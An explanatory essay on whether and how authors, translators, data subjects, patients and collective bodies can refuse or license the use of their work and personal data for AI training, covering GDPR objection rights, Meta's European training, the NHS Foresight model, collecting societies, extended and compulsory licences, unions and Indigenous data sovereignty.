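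The same pairs are excellent training data for a translation system because each one contains both the input and the desired output. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (Yamada, 2026) traces how these pairs reach developers. Most agency contracts assign the translation memory to the agency or its client. The agency may then train its own translation system on it or sell it to another company. Translators who correct machine output also supply data, since each correction shows what the system got wrong.

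By that point the translator has usually lost the right to object, because she has transferred her economic rights along with the text. A database that an agency has built up over ten years may also contain sentences that one person translated, a second revised and a third adapted for another client. The database can be licensed without anyone listing the people who made it.

Yamada wants standard contracts to treat AI training as a separate use, with its own consent clause and payment. This would help with future work. He also proposes that translators attach machine-readable opt-outs to the translations they deliver. That seems much less useful, because a translator who has assigned her rights has none left to reserve, and the client can delete the opt-out.

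Some translators would agree to some uses of their work. Yamada distinguishes open translation models, which speakers of smaller languages and aid agencies can use freely, from commercial systems that their owners charge for. A translator might happily give her work to the first and withhold it from the second. If an agency sells the whole database to the highest bidder, she has no way to express that preference.

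### The case for one negotiator

Publishers argue that authors do better when somebody negotiates for all of them. A philosopher with one monograph has little to offer Microsoft, but a publisher with 45,000 books can set conditions. Cambridge made the attribution of sources a "red line" and told companies there would be no deal without it. Roy Kaufman, an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on publishers' behalf, similarly argues in The Scholarly Kitchen that most publishers are small and that collective licences give them access to buyers they would struggle to reach alone.

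This is a good argument for having a negotiator, but not for letting the negotiator ignore the people it represents. Cambridge and HarperCollins both bargained centrally and asked their authors. The Authors Guild understands that HarperCollins changed its terms after hearing from authors and agents.

The argument about vetoes is more persuasive. A developer wants a large collection without gaps, and every author who refuses or doesn't answer makes it smaller. As happened with Cambridge's stalled books, one co-author who doesn't reply can block the others, including those who would like the money. Asking is also slow and expensive. In March 2025, a year after it started, Cambridge was still in talks with AI companies, while Taylor & Francis had completed two deals in 2024.

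Cambridge eventually got its deal with only part of its list, so vetoes don't necessarily make a catalogue unsaleable. Vetoes could still make a publisher miss its best chance to sell if demand fades, as Johns Hopkins feared. Taylor & Francis had no new one-off contracts in early 2026, which is consistent with fading demand, but Wiley's continued growth is not. Smaller presses may also find it harder to ask their authors. Johns Hopkins had far fewer authors to contact than Cambridge, but it presumably also had a much smaller staff to do it.

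## Data protection: the right to object and those who cannot use it

A reporter who has signed away her copyright may still have rights under data protection law, and so may a patient who never owned his medical notes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives these rights to the data subject, the identifiable living person the personal data is about. Data subjects can't sell these rights, so a memoirist who sells her copyright to a publisher can still object to what a developer does with the facts of her life. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must respond to her even if they have no contract.

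Personal data include more than names and addresses. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an article or forum post can be its author's personal data if someone can work out who the author is.

If a developer removes everything that could identify the reporter from her articles, she probably loses her claim under the GDPR, even though the articles stay in the training set. The law gives her some control over a developer's use of information about her, but much less over training on her work.

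### Who decides whether to ask

Anyone who uses personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, and consent is only one of them. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), which applies these rules to AI models, the board confirms that no basis ranks above the others and that controllers identify the appropriate one themselves. The developer therefore makes the first decision about whether it has to ask anybody. Four of the bases show how much depends on this:

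| Legal basis | Does the controller ask first? | What the person can do later | If the person never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes | Withdraw it at any time, without a reason | The data stay out |
| Legitimate interests | No | Object under Article 21 | The data go in |
| Public task, mainly for public bodies | No | Object under Article 21 | The data go in |
| Contract with the person | Only about the contract | End the contract; Article 21 doesn't apply | The data go in if the contract requires it |

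For scraped data, the EDPB thinks consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis". A developer that scrapes the web has no relationship with the people whose data it collects and usually can't identify them all to ask for consent. Private developers mostly rely on legitimate interests instead. The awkward result is that a developer can more easily justify not asking for consent if it collects data from more people.

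The Law Society of Ireland's *Two can keep a secret* points out that this choice gives people the right to object under Article 21. That right is weaker than the right to withdraw consent. The person must object on grounds relating to her "particular situation", and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that outweigh her interests. Only an objection to direct marketing needs no grounds and always succeeds. A company may choose to accept every objection to AI training, but Article 21 doesn't require it to.

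### The three-part test

To rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, a developer has to pass all three parts of a test. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board in September 2024 how the test works for AI models, and the board adopted its opinion that December.

First, the developer needs a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. This requirement is not hard to meet, and the EDPB has since indicated that a developer can meet it for a general-purpose model whose uses are still undecided. In that case, it recommends that the developer state whether its aim is, for example, commercial or scientific.

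Second, the developer must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could build an equally good chatbot without usernames and home addresses, it has to leave them out. Regulators should pay particular attention to the amount of data. But a developer can nearly always argue that more text would make a better model, so this requirement seems more likely to shrink a dataset than to prevent training.

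Most disputes are about the third part, which weighs the developer's interest against those of the people concerned. Regulators can consider how sensitive the data are, how their use might affect people, and whether people could reasonably expect that use. The opinion specifically mentions whether people are "actually aware that their personal data is online at all". Suppose a developer scrapes two posts from the same public forum. One is a complaint about a phone, written last month by a user who knows that anyone can read it. The other was written in 2009 by a woman describing a miscarriage in a support group that she believed was closed. The developer has a much weaker case for using the second post.

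If the balance goes against the developer, the developer can try to change the outcome with measures beyond those the law requires. The board's examples include an unconditional opt-out offered before training begins, so an opt-out can help a developer show that it doesn't need consent. The developer does this balancing itself. A regulator or court may check the result later, but the people whose interests are weighed against the developer's normally take no part.

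### Meta and its European users

Meta first planned to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. It postponed the training after the privacy organisation noyb filed complaints in eleven countries and the Irish Data Protection Commission intervened. The Commission leads supervision of Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), Meta then worked with the regulator and developed safeguards such as a right to object and the removal of identifying details. Article 21 had already given users the right to object, so Meta could only make that right easier to use.

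The Data Protection Commission prefers to settle such matters early. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI products as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets it influence a design before any processing starts. This can protect millions of people who would never file a complaint. It also means that the regulator and the company discuss between themselves what an objection will look like.

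On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that it would begin training on 27 May. The Cologne judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, lists the material as adults' profile pictures, their activity in public groups and on public pages, their comments and reviews, and their conversations with Meta's AI. Meta notified users through its apps or by email, according to Mondaq. The last day to object before training started was 26 May (Loschelder, 2025). Meta promised to honour every objection, which is more than Article 21 requires.

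Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, thought Meta had no legal basis for any of this. heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the association sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May, four days before the training was due to begin.

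The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and saw no equally effective way to do so with less personal data. In weighing that interest against the rights of the people affected, they gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that Meta would remove direct identifiers such as full names and email addresses. Users could also keep their posts out of the training data by objecting or by making them private. The court conceded that people who had posted before Meta announced its plans in 2024 could not have expected this use, but thought it was enough that they could still object.

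That last step is the weakest part of the judgment. Someone who abandoned her Facebook account in 2014 may have left ten years of public posts behind. Meta's notice will have gone to an app she no longer opens or an email address she no longer reads. She could not have expected the training when she wrote the posts, and she is among the least likely to learn that she can object. The safeguard that tipped the balance hardly works for former users like her, who most need the balancing test's protection.

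The judges had eleven days to decide the case in urgent proceedings, where parties present whatever evidence they can produce quickly. Loschelder notes that the judgment is final, but a court hearing a full case could still reach a different result. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a different view at the time and had begun urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). He dropped them after the Cologne ruling because he preferred a common European approach.

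#### The form in October 2026

Seventeen months later, Europeans could still object. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes two Instagram users who found the form through the app's privacy centre, gave their reasons and received emails from Meta approving their objections. Two approvals don't show how often Meta refuses, but they are consistent with its promise. The form covers only personal data, so a company can't use it to protect its website.

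Cole then tried it with an American account. With the connection routed through London, the options appeared, but the form returned an error message that it was available only in certain regions. A Belgian connection gave the same result. Cole suspects that who can object depends on the country where the account was opened. The article also states that the GDPR requires explicit consent to use personal data. This is a common misunderstanding. If it were true, Meta would have had to ask Europeans first, and they wouldn't need an objection form.

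An objection made in October 2026 also achieves less than one made in May 2025. It can keep posts out of later training, but it comes too late for the models Meta has trained on them since 27 May 2025.

### A friend's photograph

Suppose Lena has never had a Facebook or Instagram account. Her friend Jonas posts a public photograph of her in a hospital bed, with the caption "Lena, two days after the operation". The photograph is personal data about Lena, and because it reveals something about her health, the GDPR protects it more strictly than most personal data. In principle, she has at least as strong a case for objecting as Jonas does.

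In practice Lena faces several obstacles. Meta sent its notices to account holders, so Jonas got one and Lena didn't. The privacy centre that Cole describes is also tied to an account. Cole saw a separate option there concerning third parties, but Lena would have to know that it existed. Meta has acknowledged in its privacy information that it may process data about people who don't use its services, for example because they appear in somebody else's picture, and that it may do so even after they object.

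Suppose Lena finds a form and Meta accepts her objection. Meta then has to find her among billions of pictures. Jonas's caption contains only her first name. Searching by face would probably work, but Lena would have to let Meta analyse her face and everyone else's to keep one photograph out of training. She could instead send Meta the address of every picture she appears in, but she is unlikely to know them all.

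The rule that can excuse developers from identifying people weakened the passer-by's position. According to the EDPB, that rule covers only the rights in Articles 15 to 20. The right to object is in Article 21, so Lena keeps it, but it doesn't help her much while Meta can't tell which data her objection applies to.

The Cologne court considered people in Lena's position when it dealt with sensitive data. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data without a special justification. Unlike users who post about their own illnesses, Lena has not made this information public herself. The judges reasoned that, because Meta wasn't looking for such data, the prohibition would apply only once the person concerned asked for her data to be removed. Lena therefore had to request protection that should have been automatic, even though she may never have seen the photograph.

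Her most effective option is to ask Jonas to delete the picture or make it private. If he agrees before Meta collects it, the picture stays out of the training data. If he refuses, she can pursue her rights against Meta or perhaps against him, but for most people that is far too much trouble over one photograph. Children are in the same position. Meta trains only on adults' accounts, but these include public pictures that parents post of their children.

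### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its new Article 88c would have stated in the GDPR that developing and operating AI can rest on legitimate interests. The proposal would also have made it easier for people to refuse. ZTFR lists an unconditional right to object among the proposal's safeguards, and EAIF (2026), an industry forum that supports the article, describes it as a right that a controller can't override. Lena would no longer have had to explain her situation, and Meta could not have overridden her objection by citing compelling grounds.

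In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, had rejected the whole article. By September, a leaked text from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, had brought it back as Article 88bis. Teachers' unions objected in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) because they feared that developers could train on data about students and educators. On 21 October, the member states adopted a version of the article as their negotiating position.

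The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, but the Council's version drops it. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), that version instead applies the existing right in Article 21 to all processing of personal data for AI, whatever its legal basis. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that this right would apply even if the Council's text didn't mention it. That is correct for training on public posts, because developers rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, which Article 21 already covers. On Cornelißen's reading, people whose data a company uses under a contract would also gain the right, since Article 21 doesn't currently cover such use.

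noyb also claims that AI companies would automatically have an overriding interest. Cornelißen disagrees, because the balancing test is part of the legal basis to which the new article refers. That seems the better reading of the article, although a judge might well find it harder to rule against training once the law names it as a legitimate interest. noyb is right that the rule would extend to people who have never been customers of an AI company and to data from decades ago. However, developers already claim to have a legitimate interest in such data, so the article would give firmer support to an existing practice.

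Another part of the Council's position could matter more to people who want to object. Pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace identifying details, would no longer count as personal data when held by a third party that can't identify anyone from it. If a hospital replaced its patients' names with codes, kept the key and sold the records to a developer that couldn't identify the patients, the developer would have no duties to them under the GDPR and wouldn't have to answer their objections. The patients could still object to the hospital if they heard about the sale in time.

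The Council would allow sensitive data in a training set only as incidental traces. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers and away from third parties. This would help Lena a little, since a developer that came across her photograph would have to act without waiting for her request.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. The German government had wanted an assessment of the effects first. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its negotiations with the Council and the Commission can't start before then.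 Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

Some of the people who would have to apply the new rule also dislike it. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The group is small and from one industry, but most still opposed a change that might benefit their employers.

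### Foresight: doctors object for 57 million patients

In a 2025 case in England, an institution objected on people's behalf. The case concerned Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers in London trained a national version on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England, the body in charge of the health service. The records covered about five years of hospital visits, vaccinations and data from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors most people in England are registered with.

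GPs had supplied their part of the data during the pandemic for Covid-19 planning and research. The researchers had approval to study Covid-19, and the project formally stayed within that purpose. But when the GPs' representatives heard about Foresight in 2025, they doubted that practices had shared the data for training a general predictive model. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had properly consulted them. NHS England paused the work while it looked into the complaint.

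#### What the doctors controlled

Each practice is the controller of its own patients' records, so it can normally refuse a university that asks for them. For the pandemic collection, however, the government used its legal powers to require practices to hand over the data. The national body that received the data became the controller of its copy, so a practice that disliked Foresight couldn't simply demand its patients' data back.

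The doctors' influence was therefore mostly political. Their organisations had supported the collection in 2020 and advised on requests to use it. They could ask NHS England to report itself to the data protection regulator, and make the next national collection much harder by withdrawing their support. This was enough to stop the project, though it is unclear whether the training has since resumed.

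#### What the patients controlled

Patients had two opt-outs, neither of them designed for AI:

- **The type 1 opt-out**, which a patient registers with her GP practice, stops identifiable data from leaving the practice for purposes other than her care. It kept her GP records out of the pandemic collection if she registered in time, but didn't remove records the practice had already sent.
- **The national data opt-out** covers confidential information that identifies a patient. It doesn't apply to de-identified data, so it didn't keep anyone out of Foresight.

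A woman who had registered a type 1 opt-out in 2019 could therefore still have been in the training data through her hospital visits and vaccinations. If she had used only the national opt-out, which many people would assume covers this kind of research, her GP records could have been there too. Neither opt-out let her refuse Foresight while allowing other Covid-19 research.

De-identification protects privacy, so it would be unfair to call it a trick for getting round patients' choices. The researchers could not take the records out of the secure environment, and a list of diagnoses is much less dangerous without a name. But rare combinations of illnesses and dates can still identify someone, and a patient may object to the purpose even if nobody could recognise her.

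#### Whose objection it was

A single patient could hardly have achieved what the GPs did within weeks. The GPs also had good reason to act, because patients tell their doctors things they tell nobody else, and some may stop if they think their records will end up in an AI system.

But the committee's complaint was that NHS England hadn't consulted the doctors. Nobody had asked the 57 million patients either, and their views probably differed. Someone with a rare disease might have been glad to contribute to a model that could help doctors recognise it earlier. The pause affected her records too, and she had no say in either the pause or the training. If NHS England had consulted the committee first and won its approval, a patient who objected to Foresight would have had no say either.

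### The position in the United States

Americans have no general federal right like the one in Article 21. Some states give people rights over their data. Californians, for instance, can ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them and can forbid it to sell their data. But California's law excludes much of what people have made public, probably including most public Instagram posts. When Cole opened Meta's privacy settings from an American location, the options to object didn't appear.

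Patients have even less control over de-identified records. Federal health privacy rules let a hospital share such records without asking the patients. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google several years of records, without names but with dates and doctors' notes, for research on predicting patients' health. A patient named Matt Dinerstein sued, arguing that Google knew enough about people to identify the patients. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that he had no standing to sue because he had not shown that Google had identified anyone or that the sharing had harmed him.

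## Collective bodies: societies, unions, communities and compulsory licences

England's family doctors were able to halt Foresight because they acted together. Other groups also negotiate or sue over AI training for people who would probably get nowhere alone. Such a group may get its authority from a contract that members sign, a law, an election at work or a community's customs. Someone who disagrees with the group has different options in each case:

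| Source of authority | Can an individual leave? | Can she overrule the group on her own material? | Can she vote on its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate each member signs (collecting society) | Yes, after a notice period | Usually not while the mandate lasts | Yes, but votes may be unequal |
| Law extending a licence to non-members | Yes, by excluding her works | Only by excluding them | Not unless she joins |
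| Recognition as bargaining agent (American union) | She can quit the union but not its contract | No | Only as a member |
| Election by the workforce (German works council) | Not while she works there | Only in court, if an agreement breaks the law | For the council's members, not on its agreements |
| Claim over shared knowledge (Indigenous community) | Depends on the community | Depends on the community | Depends on the community |
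| Statute removing refusal (India's plan) | No | No | Only as a citizen |

### Collecting societies

A collecting society licenses works for many rightholders at once and distributes the fees. Radio stations pay one because they can't negotiate with every songwriter they play. Each songwriter signs a mandate, a contract listing the rights the society manages for her. Under the EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management, she must consent specifically to each category of rights. She can later withdraw a category or leave altogether. The society can require up to six months' notice and may delay the change until the end of its financial year.

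Members vote on general policy at an annual assembly, but the directive lets countries tie voting rights to length of membership or to the money a member receives. At GEMA, the German music society, full members with a record of minimum earnings vote directly, while the other members, a much larger group, elect delegates. A star with a back catalogue to license may see AI training differently from a beginner who writes advertising jingles, which a music generator can easily replace.

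Kopiosto, which represents Finnish authors and publishers, added AI training to its mandate in 2025. Members who accept the amendment let Kopiosto monitor their rights and act against unauthorised training. Kopiosto argues that individual authors can't make agreements with large technology companies, which is true of nearly all authors. An author who ignores the amendment keeps the right to refuse training on her work, but that right may be of little use against a developer that has never heard of her.

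A society with a suitable mandate can also reserve rights for its whole repertoire, as the French music society SACEM did in October 2023. The Danish music society Koda instead recommended that its members reserve their rights (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). Neither method puts a signal on the lyrics sites that crawlers visit, and a court may not accept a notice on SACEM's own pages as machine-readable.

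#### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA avoided that problem by suing over lyrics that ChatGPT could recite. *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (Aera, 2026) reports that the Munich case concerned texts by nine German authors. The court viewed memorised lyrics as copies (examined in detail in Vislie's *AI-trening*, 2026), so OpenAI couldn't rely on the mining exception for them. *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (Hitz, 2026) explains that simple prompts were enough to produce whole lyrics and that the court held the operator responsible for the result. GEMA lost on one point, its claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled versions of their lyrics to them.

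A single songwriter could have typed the same prompts, but she would have had to pay for a lawsuit against OpenAI. GEMA's interest differs somewhat from hers. In 2024 it proposed a licence under which AI companies would pay 30% of their net income from generating music, so it is suing partly to get developers to negotiate. A songwriter who never wants a model to learn from her work benefits from the judgment only until GEMA and OpenAI agree on a price. She would then have to withdraw her AI rights from GEMA. Whether she can do that and still collect her radio royalties through GEMA depends on how its contract divides the rights.

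#### The French licence for scripts

Under French law, authors can transfer their economic rights but keep their moral rights, which include the right to be credited and the right to object when someone distorts their work. In 2024 SACD, a society for dramatists and screenwriters, licensed its repertoire to Genario, an AI service that helps people write scripts. *Danish Presidency* (2025), a response to a government questionnaire by SAA, the European federation of such societies, states that authors receive a percentage of Genario's revenue and keep their moral rights under the licence.

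A screenwriter could therefore object if Genario turned her tragedy into a recognisable but mangled comedy, even though SACD had licensed the script. She would find it much harder to object to Genario using the script at all, because SACD gave permission on her behalf. The licence doesn't cover the general-purpose models that Genario is built on, whose developers would need their own permission.

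Few developers have asked for a collective licence. The Swedish music society STIM launched one for AI in September 2025, and societies in Britain and the United States have announced others. But Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* quotes an EU Council questionnaire's finding that such licensing for training "remains rare in the EU". SAA complains that when its members approach AI companies, the companies either don't reply or say that the mining exception protects them. A developer that believes it needs no licence has little reason to buy one from a society.

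### Nordic licences and uses that may already be free

The Nordic societies have had more success with organisations that use AI than with the companies that build it. *Licensing works for AI* (2026), by Still, a legal adviser at Finland's Ministry of Finance, examines whether the societies' licences comply with EU law. It compares their practice with the directive on collective rights management and the 2019 copyright directive, but does not assess whether the law itself is good.

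In Still's view, two cases are clear. Anyone who includes protected material in an AI system's output needs permission, and anyone whose use clearly falls under a copyright exception does not. There is a good deal of uncertainty between these cases, especially about how far the mining exceptions cover training generative models and the services that follow. Still's question is whether a society may extend its licences to uses that an exception already allows.

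The directive on collective management requires societies and their customers to negotiate in good faith, and requires tariffs to be reasonable in relation to, among other things, the economic value of the rights in use. If the law already lets a company analyse a set of articles for free, a licence for that analysis gives it no new right. A society that charges for such a licence, or lets customers believe they need one, risks breaching both rules.

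Kopiosto's *Frequently asked questions about the AI extension* shows where this could arise. Since 1 January 2026, the society's ordinary copying licence has let companies and public bodies put published works into AI tools that only their own staff can use, for instance to get a summary or a translation. The tool must not store the material for training. Staff must name the source, keep the output inside the organisation, and not ask the tool to imitate anyone's style. A customer needs an additional licence to fine-tune its internal tool, that is, to train an existing model further on selected works.

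Kopiosto tells customers that entering a work into an AI tool always requires permission, and that its licence doesn't cover text and data mining, which often needs no permission. But entering works into an AI tool can itself be text and data mining. Suppose an analyst in Helsinki gives her company's AI tool 3,000 newspaper articles and asks which complaints about electric cars have become more common. That matches the legal definition of mining. If she gives it one article and asks for a half-page version, she is probably adapting the work. Asking it to summarise what thirty articles have in common could be either.

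The best argument for the licence is that the analyst can't check thirty articles for rights reservations in a morning, so her employer may gladly pay for certainty. Danish publishers have reserved their rights so widely that a licence there covers much that the exception does not. But the price should reflect only the uses that need permission. Kopiosto bases its prices on research into how much staff copy in each industry, and is raising them over two years because of the AI extension. To show that those prices are fair, Kopiosto would have to estimate how much of the copying is mining that the law already allows.

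Wyber (2026), in *Apply AI?*, objects from the perspective of libraries and researchers, who pay for many of these licences. Societies told Swedish universities not to have Microsoft's Copilot summarise other people's works, although a researcher might want exactly this help. Wyber fears that rightholders will collect three times for one article: from a reader for access, from an AI company for building its service, and from the reader again for using that service on the article. Five Nordic music societies did announce in April 2025 that they would license AI music at three stages: training, the AI service and the use of its output (Teosto, *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI*, 2025). Charging at several stages isn't necessarily unfair, since hotels and radio stations both pay for the same song. Wyber's complaint is strongest for research, because no contract can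 override the research exception.

Authors may also struggle to trace the money. Kopiosto passes its fees to member organisations, which distribute them "in the form of various grants and awards, among other things". A journalist whose article many Finnish companies have pasted into a chatbot may therefore receive less than a novelist who wins a grant.

### Extended licences: non-members are in unless they leave

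Under extended collective licensing, a law extends a collecting society's licence to rightholders who are not members. The Nordic countries have used this for decades in areas such as broadcasting and copying in schools, where a licence covering only members' works would be nearly useless. Article 12 of the 2019 copyright directive lets any EU country do the same in well-defined areas where asking each rightholder would be impractical. The society must represent enough rightholders in the field, treat non-members equally and publicise the scheme. Non-members must be able to exclude their works easily at any time.

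On 8 December 2025, Denmark approved the first such licence for AI. It lets the society Tekst & Node license literary works for AI tools in schools and for internal use in companies and institutions. Many Danish rightholders had already reserved their rights against mining, so Foged notes that they would have to opt out twice to stay out altogether.

A company with a licence from Tekst & Node may put a Danish essayist's work into an internal chatbot unless she has opted out with Tekst & Node directly, even if she has already reserved her rights and might reasonably think she has refused. Foged points out that missing this second opt-out has less serious consequences than missing the first. An author who misses the first lets others mine her work for free and without reporting it, while one who misses the second is entitled to a share of the fees, under fixed terms. That is a real advantage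 for an author who mainly wants payment, but if she meant to refuse, the extension permits the use anyway in return for a fee.

The scheme works only if people hear about it. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a presentation on extended licensing, lists rightholders' lack of information among the practical weaknesses, along with claims that societies have abused their strong bargaining position. Rightholders also can't always opt out. Finnish law lets them prohibit most uses under extended licences, but not photocopying or the retransmission of broadcasts, according to the Ministry of Education and Culture's *Extended collective licensing*.

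Spain tried to use the model for generative AI in general. Wolters Kluwer reports that the government published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later because authors' organisations strongly opposed it. SAA adds that the government promised to bring the parties together instead. The decree was meant to pay authors, and its licence would have included even those who belonged to no society and missed the announcement. Its effect would also have been limited, because an extended licence under Article 12 is valid only in the country that adopts it. A developer would have had to collect such licences one country at a time.

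Price is another difficulty. ICLE, an American research centre that favours letting developers train freely and policing what their models produce, argues that nobody can work out what one text adds to a model trained on billions. A flat division shows how little there might be to share:

€300 million in fees ÷ 600 million works = €0.50 per work

Finding the author and transferring the money could easily cost more than the payment itself. ICLE also expects voluntary collecting societies to miss independent creators, and warns that a compulsory society could become a monopoly. An extended collective licence would cover those creators, but not people who have no copyright to license, such as the employee who wrote the text or the patient it describes.

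### India: payment without refusal

India's government has considered a mandatory licence with no opt-out. In December 2025, a committee led by its industry department published *One nation one license one payment* (2025), a working paper on AI training and copyright. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted an exception that would let them train on protected works, and a small group accepted an opt-out. Instead of either, the committee proposed that developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed "as a matter of right", but would have to pay royalties set under a statute, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*.

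The committee has a serious case against opt-outs. Once a developer has stripped a file of its metadata and processed it, the creator's refusal is no longer attached to it. BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training* summarises the argument that opt-outs also burden creators with the work of refusing and may leave models with poorer data. Compulsory licences also have precedents. In the United States, a songwriter whose song is already on sale can't stop anyone who pays the statutory rate from recording a cover version. But a cover brings her song to new listeners, usually with her name on it, whereas a model may help somebody else write a song that replaces hers.

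A new central body would run the scheme and pay royalties once a year through copyright societies. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the plan, points out that only registered works would earn royalties. A Marathi poet who posts her poems online without registering them could neither refuse their use in training nor collect royalties for it. Because the scheme covers only "lawfully accessed" work, the one way to withhold work is to put it behind a paywall or keep it offline. As with the European mining exception, only whoever controls access can do that.

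The plan has stalled, and India's Copyright Act has not changed. The committee promised a second paper, on who owns AI output and who is liable for it, by February 2026, but had not prepared one by 4 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that Justice Amit Bansal provisionally considered the training fair dealing, a use that needs no permission. He thought it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model with licences from many sources. The committee's blanket licence would largely avoid that difficulty because developers would need only one licence. The ruling is interim, concerns ANI's facts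 and doesn't settle the law. But while it stands, Indian authors in ANI's position can't refuse the use of their work, and they don't get the royalty that was meant to replace that right.

### Unions and works councils

Many performers and writers can't license anything through a society because a company already holds their rights. In June 2026, Nordic performers' organisations complained that record companies were making AI deals with technology companies behind closed doors, and demanded collective agreements (Sanganee 2026, in *Nordisk kunstnerfront*). In September, Dutch journalists' and authors' associations protested at Meta's Amsterdam office with the collecting society Lira (van der Ceelen 2026, in *Opstand.ai*).

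Because Hollywood studios own the scripts they commission, the Writers Guild of America wrote to the heads of the studios in December 2024 and urged them to take legal action against the technology companies. *The Atlantic* had already found dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes in a dataset used for AI training. The Guild argued that the studios had a duty to act as well as an interest in doing so. Under its contract, some writers of original scripts keep certain rights, which the studios hold in trust for them and must therefore protect.

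Disney and Universal sued the AI image company Midjourney in June 2025, over pictures of their characters rather than scripts. That December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI, and the Guild objected. The writers had asked for help from a copyright owner that could also sell licences and had its own reasons to do so.

The contract that ended the Guild's 2023 strike, and ran until May 2026, didn't settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI. The Guild reserved the right to argue that such use was unlawful or broke the contract. An individual writer could not have negotiated her own terms on this point, because American law makes a recognised union the only bargaining agent for everyone in the group it represents. She could resign from the Guild and still work under the contract, but she would lose her vote on the next one.

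The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, handled digital replicas differently in its 2023 contract. A studio generally needs an actor's consent to create a digital copy of them, and has to describe the intended use. The union negotiated these conditions, but each member decides whether to consent. Individual consent is easier to apply to a face, which belongs to one person, than to a script that several people have rewritten.

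#### Two German cases

In Germany, employees at all but the smallest workplaces can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024, a works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through accounts they had opened themselves. The court refused, reasoning that OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer couldn't see those records and so couldn't use them to monitor anyone.

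The dispute was about using ChatGPT, not directly about training, but the reasoning matters for both. The council's power depended on monitoring by the employer. If an outside developer learns from employees' prompts that the employer never sees, that power may not apply, even if the employees object. The power is more useful when an employer wants to record its own call centre staff to train a system to replace them.

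A council's agreement also binds employees who dislike it, although they can challenge it in court. One German company had agreed with its works council which staff data it could load into new personnel software for testing. It also loaded other data, including salaries and private addresses, and an employee sued. In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's basic rules and that judges may review them fully. The Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee €200. The case didn't involve AI training, but the same rule would apply to an agreement that let an employer train AI on its staff's emails, so a council could negotiate the conditions but not waive employees' data protection rights.

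### Communities and shared knowledge

Copyright and data protection both start from individuals or companies. Neither fits a song that a people has handed down for centuries, or a language. Indigenous researchers and organisations have therefore developed the idea of data sovereignty, under which a people governs data about its members, lands and culture. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles:

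- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
- **Authority to control:** they should be able to govern how others use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should show how they support the people it comes from.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing should guide every stage, including future uses.

The CARE principles were written in response to an earlier set called FAIR, under which scientists should make data easy to find and reuse. Data that fully meets the FAIR principles can still make it easier for outsiders to profit from a community. CARE has no legal force of its own, so communities have to write it into contracts, research rules or laws.

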